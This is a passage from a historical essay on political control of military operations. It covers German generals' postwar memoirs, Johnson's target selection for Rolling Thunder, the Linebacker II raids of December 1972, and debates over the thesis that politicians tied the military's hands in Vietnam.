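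Guderian's family also had some influence over what biographers wrote. His son let the British writer Kenneth Macksey use the papers, and in return read and commented on Macksey's drafts. Macksey's 1975 biography closely follows *Panzer Leader*, and Stahel takes Kluge's lenient version of the halt order from it. Kluge may have put it that way to Guderian, but he killed himself in 1944 and could not give his own account of their quarrel.

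Several men who had supported Hitler over Stalingrad were dead too. Jeschonnek and Göring had killed themselves, and the Allies had hanged Keitel and Jodl. Zeitzler, who had argued for a breakout, survived to describe how he had confronted Göring, and Manstein to explain his own advice. The postwar accounts therefore include many generals who opposed Hitler and few who encouraged him. An adviser who outlives a leader can choose which of his own warnings to recall, and often nobody is left who remembers him agreeing. Zhukov and Vasilevsky, who outlived Stalin, had the same advantage.

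Papers from the time are a better guide, but some were altered later by the people who wrote them. Halder edited his diary heavily after the war, as Readly's *The Stalingrad Myths* (2023) and Megargee both note. Even so, he kept his entry for 3 July 1941, in which he judged that the campaign had been won within fourteen days. The diary is therefore fairly good evidence of his mistakes, which he had every reason to remove, but poor evidence of his foresight.

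Letters from the front suggest that the generals' habit of blaming others began before the defeat. According to *Hitler's Panzer Generals* (2023), in 1941 the four armoured commanders credited themselves with successes and blamed failures on individuals who had not supported them. They hardly mentioned the Red Army's countermeasures or their own supply problems. They wrote as if the right decisions by the army command would settle the campaign, and the memoirs rest on the same assumption.

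### What survives of the generals' case

The generals were right that Hitler steadily took authority away from them and that this did harm. Megargee thinks Hitler's later interventions in operations helped less than his order to stand before Moscow, but were never as absolute or as damaging as the generals claimed. The case against Hitler is strongest at Stalingrad, where it doesn't depend on memoirs. Weichs and Paulus sent their warnings in November 1942, and Richthofen recorded his in a diary he had little chance to rewrite, since he died in July 1945. Halder's claim that Paulus could have broken out is less certain, because the army was already short of fuel when it was surrounded.

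The generals' postwar writings do not all err in the same direction. Günther Blumentritt credited Hitler with saving the army before Moscow, although he was one of the US programme's keenest contributors and spent years defending the German officer corps. If Stahel is right that commanders saved the army by evading the halt order, Blumentritt gave Hitler too much credit and his own colleagues too little. Historians therefore have to check each claim against what the officers advised before they knew the result, rather than assume that Hitler was always better than the generals made him look.

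## 1965–1968: Johnson and the targets of Rolling Thunder

After Vietnam, American generals also blamed a political leader for losing their war. Their claims are easier to check than the Germans' because aides took notes at many of President Lyndon Johnson's meetings, and he recorded some of his telephone calls. The United States was supporting the government of South Vietnam against the Viet Cong, Communist insurgents whom North Vietnam supplied and reinforced. On 2 March 1965, 104 American and 19 South Vietnamese aircraft opened Operation Rolling Thunder by bombing a supply depot and a small naval base in the North. The bombing campaign lasted until 31 October 1968. American aircraft flew more than 350,000 combat sorties (single flights by one aircraft) over the North during the campaign, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

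The bombing had three aims: to slow the movement of men and supplies to the South, to raise South Vietnamese morale, and to convince North Vietnam's leaders that continuing the war would hurt them. In *Rolling Thunder and the Law of War*, Parks describes in detail how the White House controlled the bombing. He was a military lawyer and argues the military's side. He has no doubt that the campaign would have ended favourably, and at a much lower cost, if Johnson had limited it only by the laws of war. His description of the procedures is more dependable than his claim about how the campaign would have ended.

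### The Chiefs' plan and Johnson's limits

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American services, proposed a campaign of about twelve weeks. Aircraft would spend two weeks cutting roads and railways in North Vietnam south of the 20th parallel, and six weeks cutting the country's road and rail links with China. They would then spend two weeks attacking ports and supply dumps, including mining the harbour at Haiphong, the main port. In the last two weeks they would attack industry outside populated areas. The Chiefs listed 94 fixed targets, most of them in the north-east. They left out government offices and anything in a city centre, and the Defense Department's general counsel found the list lawful.

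Johnson and his Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, accepted neither the stages nor the list. They began with limited attacks in southern North Vietnam and gradually moved the bombing north, halting it seven times. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 a*, a chapter of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, summarises their policy as emphasising the threat of further bombing, minimising Hanoi's loss of face and avoiding undue risks of escalation. The theory was that North Vietnam would give way to save what it still had, so threatening a power station was more useful than destroying it. The Chiefs wanted to destroy the station before the North Vietnamese could put guns around it.

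The White House also closed large areas to bombing or kept them under its own control.

| Area | Distance | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Outer zones around Hanoi and Haiphong | 30 and 10 miles | White House approval for each target, with limited permission to strike again |
| Inner zones around Hanoi and Haiphong | 10 and 4 miles | White House approval, which it gave less often, and no permission to strike again |
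| Chinese border | 30 miles deep in the west, 25 in the east | Off limits, with some exceptions from the second half of 1967 |
| Phuc Yen, the main jet fighter base | 10 miles | Off limits until October 1967 |

Pilots could not attack dams, dikes, hydroelectric plants or fishing boats anywhere. Bridges counted as fixed targets, so they needed White House approval. Johnson approved targets in weekly packages at first and later in monthly ones. Parks complains that this discouraged the military from planning the campaign as a whole.

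### How a target reached the president

The navy's carrier force off the Vietnamese coast and the Seventh Air Force proposed targets. A joint committee combined the proposals and sent them, through the Pacific headquarters of the two services, to Admiral Ulysses Grant Sharp, who commanded all American forces in the Pacific from Honolulu. His staff reviewed the list and passed it to the Joint Chiefs in Washington, who reviewed it again, justified each target and ranked them.

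McNamara then gave the list to civilians in his office of International Security Affairs. According to Parks, the officers had judged each target as part of a system, while the civilians judged it in isolation and by American standards. The military wanted to bomb a factory that made 11,000 tyres a year, because North Vietnam had 15,000 trucks on its supply routes and few spare tyres. The civilians noted that the factory made only about thirty tyres a day, fewer than any American manufacturer. That comparison was irrelevant, but the military's case was also incomplete, because its strength depended on how quickly the Soviet Union or China could send replacements.

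The same office raised the military's estimates of aircraft losses and civilian deaths, the latter partly by counting people who worked inside the target. The Chiefs had no chance to contest the new figures. The office also suggested restrictions on how to carry out each attack. The State Department then checked whether a strike would disturb any peace initiative, and McNamara discussed the list with Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, before it went to the White House.

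Johnson chose Rolling Thunder's targets over lunch, usually on a Tuesday. Notes from May 1967 held by the National Security Archive (1967) describe meetings of about two hours, where the group made a good share of all foreign policy decisions. The regular guests were Rusk, McNamara, national security adviser Walt Rostow and press secretary George Christian. A single sheet for each target gave its military value, the risk to American aircraft, the likely civilian casualties and the danger to foreigners, and the guests graded the target on each. Johnson looked at the average grades and picked the targets himself. The group could then set the number of aircraft, the date, the route and the weapons.

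General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, attended about three of these lunches a quarter. He became a regular guest only in October 1967, according to the Chiefs' official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the War in Vietnam, 1960–1968* (Cosmas, 2009). For most of the campaign, Johnson chose targets without the country's senior military adviser present, and usually heard the Chiefs' views from McNamara, who often disagreed with them.

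### What Johnson decided himself

On the morning of 28 June 1966, McNamara telephoned Johnson to ask permission to bomb the two main oil depots near Hanoi and Haiphong that evening. The State Department's Office of the Historian published much of the conversation in an *Editorial Note*. Johnson had already agreed to the strikes in principle, but he worried about hitting a Soviet tanker in the harbour, about senators who were about to speak against the war, and about whether "we get enough out of this for the price we pay". McNamara said the raids had some military value, though less than the Chiefs claimed, and would hurt the morale of enemy soldiers in the South. He offered to send the order and cancel it later if Johnson changed his mind.

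Johnson then asked McNamara a leading question, whether things were going reasonably well in the South, and McNamara said they were. But when Johnson mentioned 6,000 American soldiers hunting an enemy force, McNamara said it scared him to see so many troops and aircraft chasing at most 2,000 "half-starved beggars", and that the enemy might be able to keep this up almost indefinitely. Johnson doubted the enemy had the manpower. McNamara said the only hope was to break their morale, and Johnson told him to go ahead with the oil strikes. That night, between 1:10 and 2:30 a.m., the president had eleven telephone conversations about how the raids had gone.

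Defence Secretary Robert McNamara had just cast doubt on the whole ground war, yet Johnson asked him almost nothing about it. This supports Cohen's charge that Johnson never probed the thinking behind the ground war. McNamara questioned some of that thinking later that year, arguing that more American troops would not kill proportionately more of the enemy, who could usually avoid battle. Even so, both he and Johnson approved the strategy of General William Westmoreland, the commander in South Vietnam.

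Sometimes Johnson's civilian advisers, rather than Johnson himself, urged restraint in the bombing. At lunch on 26 September 1967, with no officer present, McNamara reported that the Chiefs wanted to remove the restrictions around Hanoi and bomb Phuc Yen. According to the Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting*, Johnson asked what the Chiefs' arguments were. McNamara listed a power station under repair, two bridges back in use and the importance of hitting industry, but said he thought none of these arguments was strong. He and Nicholas Katzenbach, Rusk's deputy, wanted to wait because Henry Kissinger, then a private citizen, was exchanging messages with North Vietnam's representative in Paris.

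Johnson thought the North Vietnamese were "playing us for suckers" and wanted to hit every target "that we dare approve" before any pause in the bombing. Washington gave permission to attack Phuc Yen that day, but withdrew it within three days and did not restore it until 24 October. Here Johnson leaned towards the Chiefs over his civilian advisers, though he relied on one of those advisers to present the Chiefs' case.

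Writers often sum up Johnson's control of the bombing with a boast about outhouses. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Stennis Slams McNamara* (2012) gives it as "They can't even bomb an outhouse without my approval," and HistoryNet as "They can't hit an outhouse without my permission!" Neither names an occasion or a witness, and the different wording suggests that people have repeated the line from memory. Johnson may well have said something like it, but the quotation is poor evidence of how the approval system worked.

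The boast was also untrue if taken literally. Parks reports that of 106,000 sorties over North Vietnam in 1966, only about 1,000 were against the 22 fixed targets that the White House had authorised. On the rest, pilots flew along roads and railways looking for trucks, trains and boats, mostly in the southern part of North Vietnam. Johnson directly controlled under 1 per cent of the flights, but his refusals affected the others too, because aircraft that could not bomb a depot in the north-east went south to look for its contents on the road. Parks puts the cost at $100,000 for each truck they destroyed. One pilot, who died attacking a single truck on his seventy-seventh mission, had written to a senator that he expected to risk his life for his country, but not in a multimillion-dollar aircraft "bombing an empty barracks or a bus".

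### Weekly lists and missile ambushes

American aircraft first spotted launch sites for Soviet surface-to-air missiles in North Vietnam in April 1965. The Chiefs asked to bomb them but did not get permission. Westmoreland later recalled that John McNaughton, who ran McNamara's office of International Security Affairs, ridiculed the request, saying that the Russians had put the missiles there only to appease Hanoi and that the North Vietnamese would not use them. On 24 July a missile shot down an American aircraft. Johnson then allowed attacks on sites south of the 20th parallel, but only on those that were firing.

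The North Vietnamese had too few missiles at first to defend everything, and the weekly target lists helped them decide where to put the ones they had. When Washington approved only a handful of targets for a week, the raids tended to return to the same area, which had few sensible approaches. Missile crews could move their launchers to prepared sites along the expected flight paths and wait. By the end of 1965 the Americans had found more than sixty sites around Hanoi and Haiphong, but they could attack one only after a photograph showed that it was occupied, and by then the crew had often left.

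To avoid the missiles, pilots flew in at 12,000 to 15,000 feet instead of 25,000 to 30,000. This used more fuel and brought them within range of anti-aircraft guns, which destroyed more aircraft than the missiles or enemy fighters did. Missile crews also learned that American pilots were not allowed to attack a site in a populated area unless it was firing, so they put sites in or beside villages. This supports the military's complaint that leaders in Washington approved targets one by one without considering how the order and timing of approvals would look to an enemy gunner.

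The system also gave Johnson a misleading picture of what his officers wanted. The Chiefs sometimes left Phuc Yen off their weekly lists because the White House had refused it so often. In August 1967 McNamara told a Senate subcommittee that Phuc Yen had been off the recommended list for nine months in 1965 and 1966 because the enemy's fighters were inactive. He also said that the United States had not lost a single aircraft to them. Parks counts four losses in those months and notes that Sharp's list had always included the base. Mountbatten's staff had trimmed their figures for Churchill in a similar way.

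### Why Johnson held back

Johnson's strongest reason for limiting the bombing was the risk that China would enter the war. In October 1950, during the Korean War, General Douglas MacArthur assured President Truman that the Chinese were unlikely to intervene. Within weeks they attacked in great force and drove the Americans out of North Korea. Any president who remembered this had good reason to doubt a general's assurances about China. China had also sent tens of thousands of anti-aircraft troops and engineers to help North Vietnam. Cosmas calls Johnson obsessed with avoiding a wider war but concedes that he had reason for concern.

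This fear led Johnson to restrict bombing in a strip along the Chinese border. In August 1967 Clark Clifford, an adviser who later replaced McNamara, and the retired general Maxwell Taylor urged him to allow attacks on particular targets inside it. Notes in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1964-1968, Volume V, Vietnam 1967* record that Johnson did not mind allowing some, but feared that airmen would stray into China. Someone pointed out that a fast jet could cross the strip in a minute and a half. Three days later William Bundy, a senior State Department official, warned that narrowing the strip could provoke "extreme reactions of some sort" from the Chinese, or at least heal their growing rift with Hanoi.

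Not everyone shared this fear. Clifford reported that none of the allied governments he had visited expected China or the Soviet Union to enter the war, and South Korea's leaders even hoped that China would. Parks thinks that a wider war was no real danger after 1965, if it ever had been, and that Johnson was mainly protecting his domestic reforms, the Great Society, from the cost of the war. Johnson did refuse to call up the reserves partly because he expected it to ruin his programme at home, although the Chiefs thought a call-up necessary if they were to give Westmoreland all the troops he wanted. But he could have feared a wider war as well, and the limits he set may have helped to prevent one.

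By Huntington's standard, it was for the president to decide whether to risk war with China and how many civilian deaths the country would accept. Parks complains that Johnson's rule was much stricter than the law. The law forbade excessive civilian casualties over a campaign, whereas the White House came to judge targets one at a time and approve only those that would cause minimal civilian casualties. Churchill's limit on French deaths before Normandy had been a single total, which left the airmen to choose the targets. Johnson was also entitled to set a strict limit, but it is harder to defend having a group that usually included no airman choose approach routes over lunch.

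Johnson's detailed control of the bombing did not even keep it coordinated with diplomacy. In late 1966 a Polish diplomat was trying to arrange talks between Washington and Hanoi. On 11 November Johnson approved attacks near Hanoi, but bad weather delayed some of them until 2 and 4 December, when the talks seemed close. The Poles protested. Johnson had already suspended other strikes in the area for a different diplomatic reason, but the suspension did not cover these. After more raids on 13 and 14 December, Hanoi broke off the contact. Cosmas doubts that the raids ruined a real chance of peace, since the Polish diplomat had misstated the American terms and may never have had a firm offer from Hanoi.

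### Would the Chiefs' plan have worked?

The military had a good argument for speed. The gradual approach gave North Vietnam time to put a quarter of a million civilians to work on air defence and half a million on repairs and transport. North Vietnam also dispersed its fuel and imported 2,000 generators before it lost its power stations. An attack on all 94 targets in the spring of 1965 would have met few missiles and far fewer guns, and would have done the same damage with fewer pilots lost.

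There was also a case for attacking farther north. Harold Brown, McNamara's Secretary of the Air Force, compared the flow of supplies to heat spreading through a material, where blocking the flow near its source has more effect than blocking it near the end. He thought that if attacks north of the 20th parallel stopped, far more supplies would reach the south of the country than extra attacks there could destroy. McNamara, however, argued that it made no difference whether an American bomb destroyed a rifle on its way into North Vietnam or on its way out.

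But North Vietnam had little industry to bomb. In their target list, the Chiefs treated the country mostly as a channel for weapons made elsewhere, and no plan included bombing the factories in the Soviet Union and China. The communist forces in South Vietnam needed little from outside. Before 1968 most of them fought as guerrillas, in short actions with long rests between, and they found most of their food locally. American analysts estimated in 1967 that they needed about 34 tons of outside supplies a day, which a dozen or so trucks could carry. Enough supplies could therefore get through even if bombing destroyed most of what was sent south.

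Several official studies predicted this difficulty or later found it. According to The New York Times, which published much of the Pentagon Papers, American intelligence agencies judged before the bombing began that it would not make Hanoi stop supporting the war in the South. In 1964 the Joint Chiefs' staff ran two SIGMA war games, in which teams of officials played the opposing governments. As American pressure grew, the players for Hanoi sent more men south. The games mostly tested gradual pressure, so they are weaker evidence against a sudden blow. In the summer of 1966 McNamara asked Jason, a group of academic scientists who advised the Pentagon, to assess the results of the bombing. They found that it had not significantly reduced the North's capacity to send men and supplies south. Cosmas attributes the same finding to McNamara's civilian experts.

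The oil strikes that Johnson had agonised over in June 1966 were something of a test of the Chiefs' approach, since officers had long asked for them. The results were inconclusive, and the disappointment strengthened McNamara's doubts. The Chiefs' supporters could reply that the North Vietnamese had dispersed much of their fuel by the time of the strikes.

By 1967 Johnson had authorised most of what the Chiefs wanted. In a May memorandum, which appears on the website *a new stategy*, McNamara and his deputy, Cyrus Vance, quoted Wheeler as saying that the campaign would soon have struck "all worthwhile fixed targets except the ports". In October an adviser told Johnson that he had approved all but 24 of the 412 fixed targets the Chiefs considered important, according to Rolling Thunder Remembered's *7 October 1967 LBJ Hit All You Can*. Johnson replied, "Hit all you can." The North kept sending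 troops south, and at the end of January 1968 the Communists attacked towns and cities across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive.

Hitting 388 targets over two and a half years gave North Vietnam time to repair early damage before later strikes, so the results do not show what a quick campaign in 1965 would have achieved. The biggest gap in the evidence concerns the ports. Johnson never mined Haiphong, and by the time Richard Nixon did in 1972, both the fighting and the diplomacy had changed. The Chiefs' plan would probably have done more damage and lost fewer American airmen. It is much less likely to have ended the war, since it still relied on Hanoi's leaders giving up, and in October 1966, after a year and a half of bombing, they decided to step up the fighting in the South.

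### The military's own mistakes

The services made the campaign less efficient in ways that Johnson had not ordered. They split North Vietnam into six areas, called route packages, and divided them between the air force and the navy instead of putting all the aircraft under one commander. Westmoreland controlled the southernmost area, and Sharp directed the rest from Honolulu. Aircraft from one service could therefore be idle, or hunting trucks, while the other had a good target in its own area.

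Each service also measured its effort in sorties, which did not show whether pilots were hitting anything. Neither service wanted to fly fewer than its rival, so when bombs ran short in 1966, aircraft went out with partial loads to keep the numbers up. Commanders also added to the restrictions. Washington told them to avoid targets in populated areas, and subordinates who feared the consequences of an incident turned this into a ban.

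Some targets went unbombed even after they had been approved. At a lunch in September 1967, recorded in another of the Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting*, McNamara said that no new approvals were necessary because the Chiefs had not yet struck 49 targets they already had permission to strike. The monsoon hampered flying for about half the year, and Johnson's rules made this worse. They often required clear skies, and a target that the airmen could not reach by a set date had to go back to the White House.

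### What the Chiefs did not say

H. R. McMaster, then a serving army officer, argued in *Dereliction of Duty* (1997) that the Joint Chiefs shared the blame because they did not tell Johnson plainly that they thought his strategy would fail. He accused them of accepting gradual measures they did not believe in, hoping to get more later, and of letting rivalry between the services keep them from offering a clear alternative.

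Cosmas supports much of this. He writes that Johnson rarely saw the Chiefs, and when he did, it was to win their endorsement for decisions he had already made. To keep them from dissenting in public, Johnson regularly gave them part of what they wanted, which let them believe they would eventually get the rest if they stayed loyal. Wheeler tried to increase the Chiefs' influence by making them agree among themselves before they wrote to McNamara. This gained them little influence, and it hid disagreements between the services that a president might have learned from.

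The charge that the Chiefs stayed silent is too broad if it includes the bombing. They asked for a faster campaign from the start and repeated the request in writing for three years, and Johnson knew what they wanted. In August 1967 several commanders made their case to the Senate subcommittee chaired by John Stennis of Mississippi, and the subcommittee's report condemned the administration's gradual approach. Johnson approved a new group of targets on 8 August, as the hearings approached, and Rolling Thunder Remembered's *13 August 1967 Special Edition The Air War a Political Brouhaha* quotes a *New York Times* report that he was responding to pressure from Congress. But the Chiefs did not give Johnson an honest estimate of whether even their own plan would make Hanoi stop.

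Unlike Brooke and his colleagues, who had refused Churchill as a group and to his face, Johnson's Chiefs sent their papers through McNamara, who thought their arguments weak. They kept accepting part of what they had asked for, and none of them resigned over it. On 31 March 1968 Johnson announced that he would stop the bombing of most of North Vietnam and would not run for president again. He still chose targets after that. The Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting* records a lunch that June at which Wheeler, now attending, told the president about two railway bridges and a siding.

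## 1972–1991: Linebacker II and the claim that politicians tied the military's hands

Richard Nixon succeeded Johnson in January 1969. Over the next three years he withdrew most American troops from Vietnam while his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, negotiated with Hanoi. In March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with a conventional army. In May Nixon mined North Vietnam's harbours and began bombing the country far more heavily in Operation Linebacker. By midsummer the bombing and South Vietnam's own troops had stopped the invasion.

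Nixon knew what the generals had said about Johnson. On 9 May he telephoned Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and told him there was "no damned excuse now", because the military had the authority it claimed it had always lacked. In the same call, recorded in American RadioWorks' *Conversation between President Nixon and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff*, he told Moorer to attack railways and fuel first, and power stations and airfields second. Setting these priorities was a much lighter form of control than choosing targets and approach routes, as Johnson had done over lunch.

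### The agreement that came before the bombing

According to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its documents on these months, the two sides were already close to agreement. By September Hanoi no longer insisted that the Americans help remove South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu. Between 8 and 11 October Kissinger and Hanoi's negotiator, Le Duc Tho, drafted a settlement. It provided for a ceasefire in place, the withdrawal of American forces and release of American prisoners within 60 days, and a council of Communists, neutrals and Thieu's government to organise elections.

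Nixon approved the terms, but Thieu rejected them on 22 October. A ceasefire in place would leave between 140,000 and 300,000 North Vietnamese soldiers inside his country, and he thought the council was a first step towards a Communist government. Nixon sent Kissinger back to Paris to reopen 69 points on Thieu's behalf. The North Vietnamese then reopened points of their own, and the talks broke down on 13 December. Nixon wanted a settlement before a new, more antiwar Congress met in January, and he decided to bomb Hanoi.

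Nixon ordered the bombing against much of the advice he received. According to HistoryNet, the secretaries of defence and state both argued against a new campaign, and Moorer supported one only if Hanoi broke a signed agreement. No agreement had been signed, so people who cite December 1972 as the moment when a president finally let the military fight are citing a decision that went beyond what the country's senior officer had recommended.

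### Eleven days of raids

Linebacker II ran from 18 to 29 December, with a day's pause for Christmas. Moorer's order to the commanders, *Message From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1972), called for a three-day "maximum effort" around Hanoi and Haiphong, which they should be ready to extend. They could attack missile sites and airfields as they saw fit and return to a target as often as necessary, freedoms that Johnson had mostly withheld. But Moorer still limited them to selected military targets, and told them to minimise the risk to civilians and avoid foreign ships.

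The main weapon was the B-52, a heavy bomber that could carry up to 30 tons of bombs and had never attacked Hanoi before. B-52s flew about 700 sorties at night and smaller aircraft about 650 by day, according to the Air Force Historical Support Division's *1972 – Operation Linebacker II*. They hit railway yards, depots, power stations and airfields. The United States lost 26 aircraft, 15 of them B-52s. North Vietnam reported 1,318 people killed in Hanoi and about 300 in Haiphong. The toll was low for so many bombs, partly because many residents had left, but bombs also struck the Bach Mai hospital and Kham Thien, a crowded street.

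On 26 December Hanoi indicated that it would return to the talks, and the parties signed an agreement on 27 January 1973. The Office of the Historian calls the agreement "remarkably similar" in its essentials to the October draft, with a few minor compromises. The North Vietnamese troops stayed in the South. John Negroponte, who worked for Kissinger, said the United States was bombing the North Vietnamese "to force them to accept our concessions."

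According to HistoryNet, Nixon's supporters claimed that the raids had forced Hanoi to make concessions, and his critics replied that the October draft and the final agreement were identical. The critics exaggerate slightly, but they are much closer to the truth. The bombing brought Hanoi back to Paris, which was Nixon's immediate aim, but it made Hanoi concede little that it had refused in October.

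The bombing may have had more effect on Saigon. Nixon's envoy, General Alexander Haig, told Thieu on 19 December that Washington would sign without him if it had to. Nixon had also promised massive air power if the Communists broke the ceasefire, and the raids made that promise easier to believe. Thieu told Haig that he was being asked to sign "a treaty for continued U.S. support". That support ended when Congress cut off money for combat operations in August 1973, and the North conquered the South in the spring of 1975.

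Supporters of bombing can make a better case from the summer of 1972 than from December. Hanoi dropped its demand about Thieu after Linebacker and the failure of its invasion, and that concession made the October draft possible.

### Flight plans from Omaha

Nixon and Moorer left the flight plans to the air force, which repeated one of the White House's old mistakes by planning the missions far from the men who flew them. The historian Marshall Michel, who interviewed crews on both sides, describes this in Smithsonian magazine's *The Christmas Bombing*. The Eighth Air Force staff on Guam had planned B-52 raids for years and could talk to the crews. For this operation, however, Strategic Air Command (SAC), which owned the bombers, did the planning at its headquarters in Omaha, Nebraska.

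SAC sent the bombers in three waves a night, four hours apart, in single file along almost identical routes. Crews had orders not to dodge missiles on the final run to the target. After dropping their bombs they had to make a steep turn, a manoeuvre designed for nuclear war, when a bomber had to escape the blast of its own bomb. SAC had not tested the turn against the radar that guided North Vietnam's missiles. When a B-52 banked, its jamming antennas, which were fixed to point downwards, swung away from the radar below.

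Dinh The Van, who commanded one of the missile battalions around Hanoi, noticed during the second wave on the first night that the jamming sometimes faded. When the third wave came in on the same route, his crew waited for the jamming to fade, fired two missiles and brought down a bomber. On the afternoon of 20 December the battalions practised on simulators for the turns they now expected, and that night they shot down six B-52s.

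SAC made that night worse by recalling the second wave because of the losses in the first, then letting the third go ahead. The missile battalions had been running short of missiles when the second wave was due, and the gap gave them time to rearm.

| Nights, December 1972 | How the B-52s attacked | B-52s lost |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | Three waves, single file, same route | 3 |
| 19 | The same | 0 (two damaged) |
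| 20 | The same, with the second wave on Hanoi recalled | 6 |
| 21 | Same route, different turn after bombing | 2 |
| 22–24 | Targets away from Hanoi | 0 |
| 26 | Over 110 bombers from all directions in 15 minutes | 2 |
| 27 | 60 bombers against Hanoi | 2 |
| 28–29 | Further raids | 0 |

Brigadier General Glenn Sullivan, who commanded the B-52s in Thailand, had lost patience by the 20th. He asked his experienced crews for better tactics and sent their suggestions straight to the head of SAC, General John Meyer, with only a copy to his own superior. Some of his staff feared he would get into trouble. The commanders on Guam then supported him. SAC changed the turn the next night but kept the route, and it let the Eighth Air Force plan the attack of 26 December.

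Better tactics may not fully explain the lower losses afterwards, since the defenders were also struggling to assemble enough missiles. SAC also had reasons for some of its choices. It had only four days between Nixon's order and the first raid, and a bomber flying straight is more likely to hit a rail yard and miss the houses beside it. But the planners in Omaha were all military professionals, and their routes were predictable. Missile crews took advantage of this in 1972, much as they had used the predictability of Johnson's weekly target lists to set ambushes in 1965. In both cases, the planners' distance from the fighting seems to have mattered more than whether they were military or civilian.

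### The case that politicians tied the military's hands

Many American officers took the eleven days of heavy bombing in December 1972 as proof of the *hands-tied thesis*, the claim that the United States lost in Vietnam because politicians restricted its military. In their view, the bombing had achieved what more than three years of restricted bombing had not, and a president who had ordered it in 1965 could have saved South Vietnam and most of the 58,000 Americans who died. Admiral Sharp, who had directed most of Rolling Thunder from Honolulu, made the case most forcefully in *Strategy for Defeat* (1978), arguing that air power had not failed but that civilians had refused to use it properly. Westmoreland made similar complaints about gradual escalation in his memoir, *A Soldier Reports* (1976).

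*The JCS 94-Target List* (Kamps, 2001) provides the best evidence for this argument. Critics had accused the Joint Chiefs of wanting to repeat the bombing of Germany against a country with almost no industry. Kamps published the Chiefs' 1964 target list and found that only 7 per cent of the entries were industrial. Most were transport links, supplies, barracks and headquarters. About 85 per cent of North Vietnam's military imports came by sea, mainly through Haiphong.

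He also cites the growth of North Vietnam's air defenses to show how much easier an early attack would have been. In September 1964 North Vietnam had 1,400 anti-aircraft guns, and it had no missile sites until the following spring. By October 1968 it had 7,500 guns and 200 missile sites. The Chiefs had planned to open with a night raid by 30 B-52s on Phuc Yen, the main fighter base, when North Vietnam still had no surface-to-air missiles.

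Kamps cites Douglas Pike, a leading American authority on the North Vietnamese, who thought all-out bombing in early 1965 could probably have got Hanoi's forces out of the South. Pike believed the 1972 raids had shocked Hanoi's leaders. Kamps also cites Bui Tin, a former North Vietnamese colonel, who said in a 1995 interview that concentrated bombing would have hurt, but Johnson's slow expansion "didn't worry us".

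But when the interviewer asked Bui Tin how the Americans could have won, he said they should have sent troops into Laos to cut the Ho Chi Minh trail, the network of roads and paths that carried men and supplies to the South. He did not mention bombing the North. Kamps's conclusion is more cautious than Sharp's. He thinks that bombing, mining and a ground operation in Laos together might have stabilised South Vietnam, and that American troops would probably have had to stay on a fortified line from the sea to Thailand. This is a serious proposal, but it would have required a much larger war than eleven days of bombing.

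### Why 1972 was a different war

According to *The Strategic Significance of Linebacker II*, the Sharp version, which treated the raids as a model for how to use air power throughout the war, dominated the air force until the late 1980s. The most influential challenge came from Mark Clodfelter, an air force officer, in *The Limits of Air Power* (1989). He pointed out that Johnson's airmen had already bombed many of the 1972 targets, so something other than the target list had to explain the difference.

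Clodfelter's explanation begins with what each president wanted. Johnson wanted Hanoi to stop fighting and South Vietnam to be stable and non-communist. By late 1972 Nixon wanted to withdraw the remaining American troops, fewer than 30,000, and bring the prisoners home without Saigon falling at once. He was willing to let the North's army stay in the South, which Hanoi could accept and still expect to win later. Michel found that Vietnamese veterans count the December raids as their victory, because they believe the Americans tried to drive their troops out of the South and failed.

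Nixon also had less to fear from Hanoi's allies. China and the Soviet Union had fought each other on their border in 1969, and both now wanted better relations with Washington. Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972. In May he mined Haiphong harbor, and two weeks later Soviet leaders still received him in Moscow. Johnson could not have counted on anything like this in 1965, only fifteen years after China's attack in Korea.

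The fighting had also changed. An invading army with tanks and heavy artillery needs fuel and shells every day, so cutting its railways weakens it quickly. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape theorized that bombing rarely makes a government give in by hurting its people or its economy, and that it works when it convinces the government that its military plan can no longer succeed. The 1972 invasion gave bombers much more to stop than a guerrilla campaign did. Pape's theory fits the summer bombing better than the December bombing, which came after the invasion had stalled, though Hanoi did have to expect similar bombing if it launched a new offensive.

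Kamps thinks Clodfelter is wrong to call the struggle before 1972 mainly a guerrilla war. From mid-1964 Hanoi was giving the Viet Cong modern rifles and forming them into divisions, and by early 1966 it was sending twelve regular battalions south each month. Kamps is right that the war did not change overnight. But American analysts estimated in 1967, when the regular units were already in the field, that these forces needed few outside supplies.

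The distribution of the bombing also counts against the hands-tied thesis. Clodfelter (2015), in *The Limits of Airpower or the Limits of Strategy*, gives about a million tons for North Vietnam, three million for Laos and Cambodia together, and four million for South Vietnam. Half the total fell on the country the Americans were defending, where commanders had much more freedom than around Hanoi but still did not win.

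The critics show that the success of 1972 is poor evidence that a fast campaign would have worked in 1965, because in 1972 Nixon was asking for less from an enemy who was easier to hurt, and Beijing and Moscow had other priorities. Their arguments don't prove that a fast campaign in 1965 would have failed.

### Summers's complaint about strategy

Harry Summers, an army colonel who had served in Vietnam, thought both sides were arguing about the wrong thing. In *On Strategy* (1982) he recalled telling a North Vietnamese colonel in Hanoi in 1975 that the North Vietnamese had never beaten the Americans on the battlefield. The colonel replied that this might be so but was also irrelevant.

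Summers argued that the United States never understood what kind of war it was in and spent its strength chasing guerrillas when the real threat was North Vietnam's regular army. He would have put American troops on a defensive line south of the border with the North and across Laos, and left the South Vietnamese to deal with the insurgents behind it. He also blamed Johnson for never asking Congress to declare war, which he thought would have committed the public to it.

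This criticism applies to generals as much as to politicians, and it is close to Cohen's complaint about Johnson. Summers cited a survey in which nearly 70 per cent of the army generals who had managed the war were unsure of its objectives. Lifting every restriction on bombing would not have made those objectives clearer to them.

Summers's own plan had problems. The line through Laos would have run through mountains and jungle, and American troops might have had to hold it for decades. In early 1971 South Vietnamese troops with American air support tried to cut the trail, but they retreated within two months after heavy losses. A large American force would have done better, but it could have brought China closer to intervening.

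### Reagan's promise and Weinberger's tests

Politicians found the hands-tied version more useful than Summers's. As Parks noted in 1982, Ronald Reagan vowed during his 1980 presidential campaign never to let American forces fight under restrictions like those in Vietnam. A candidate was unlikely to lose votes by making this promise, since he could praise the soldiers and blame a previous government.

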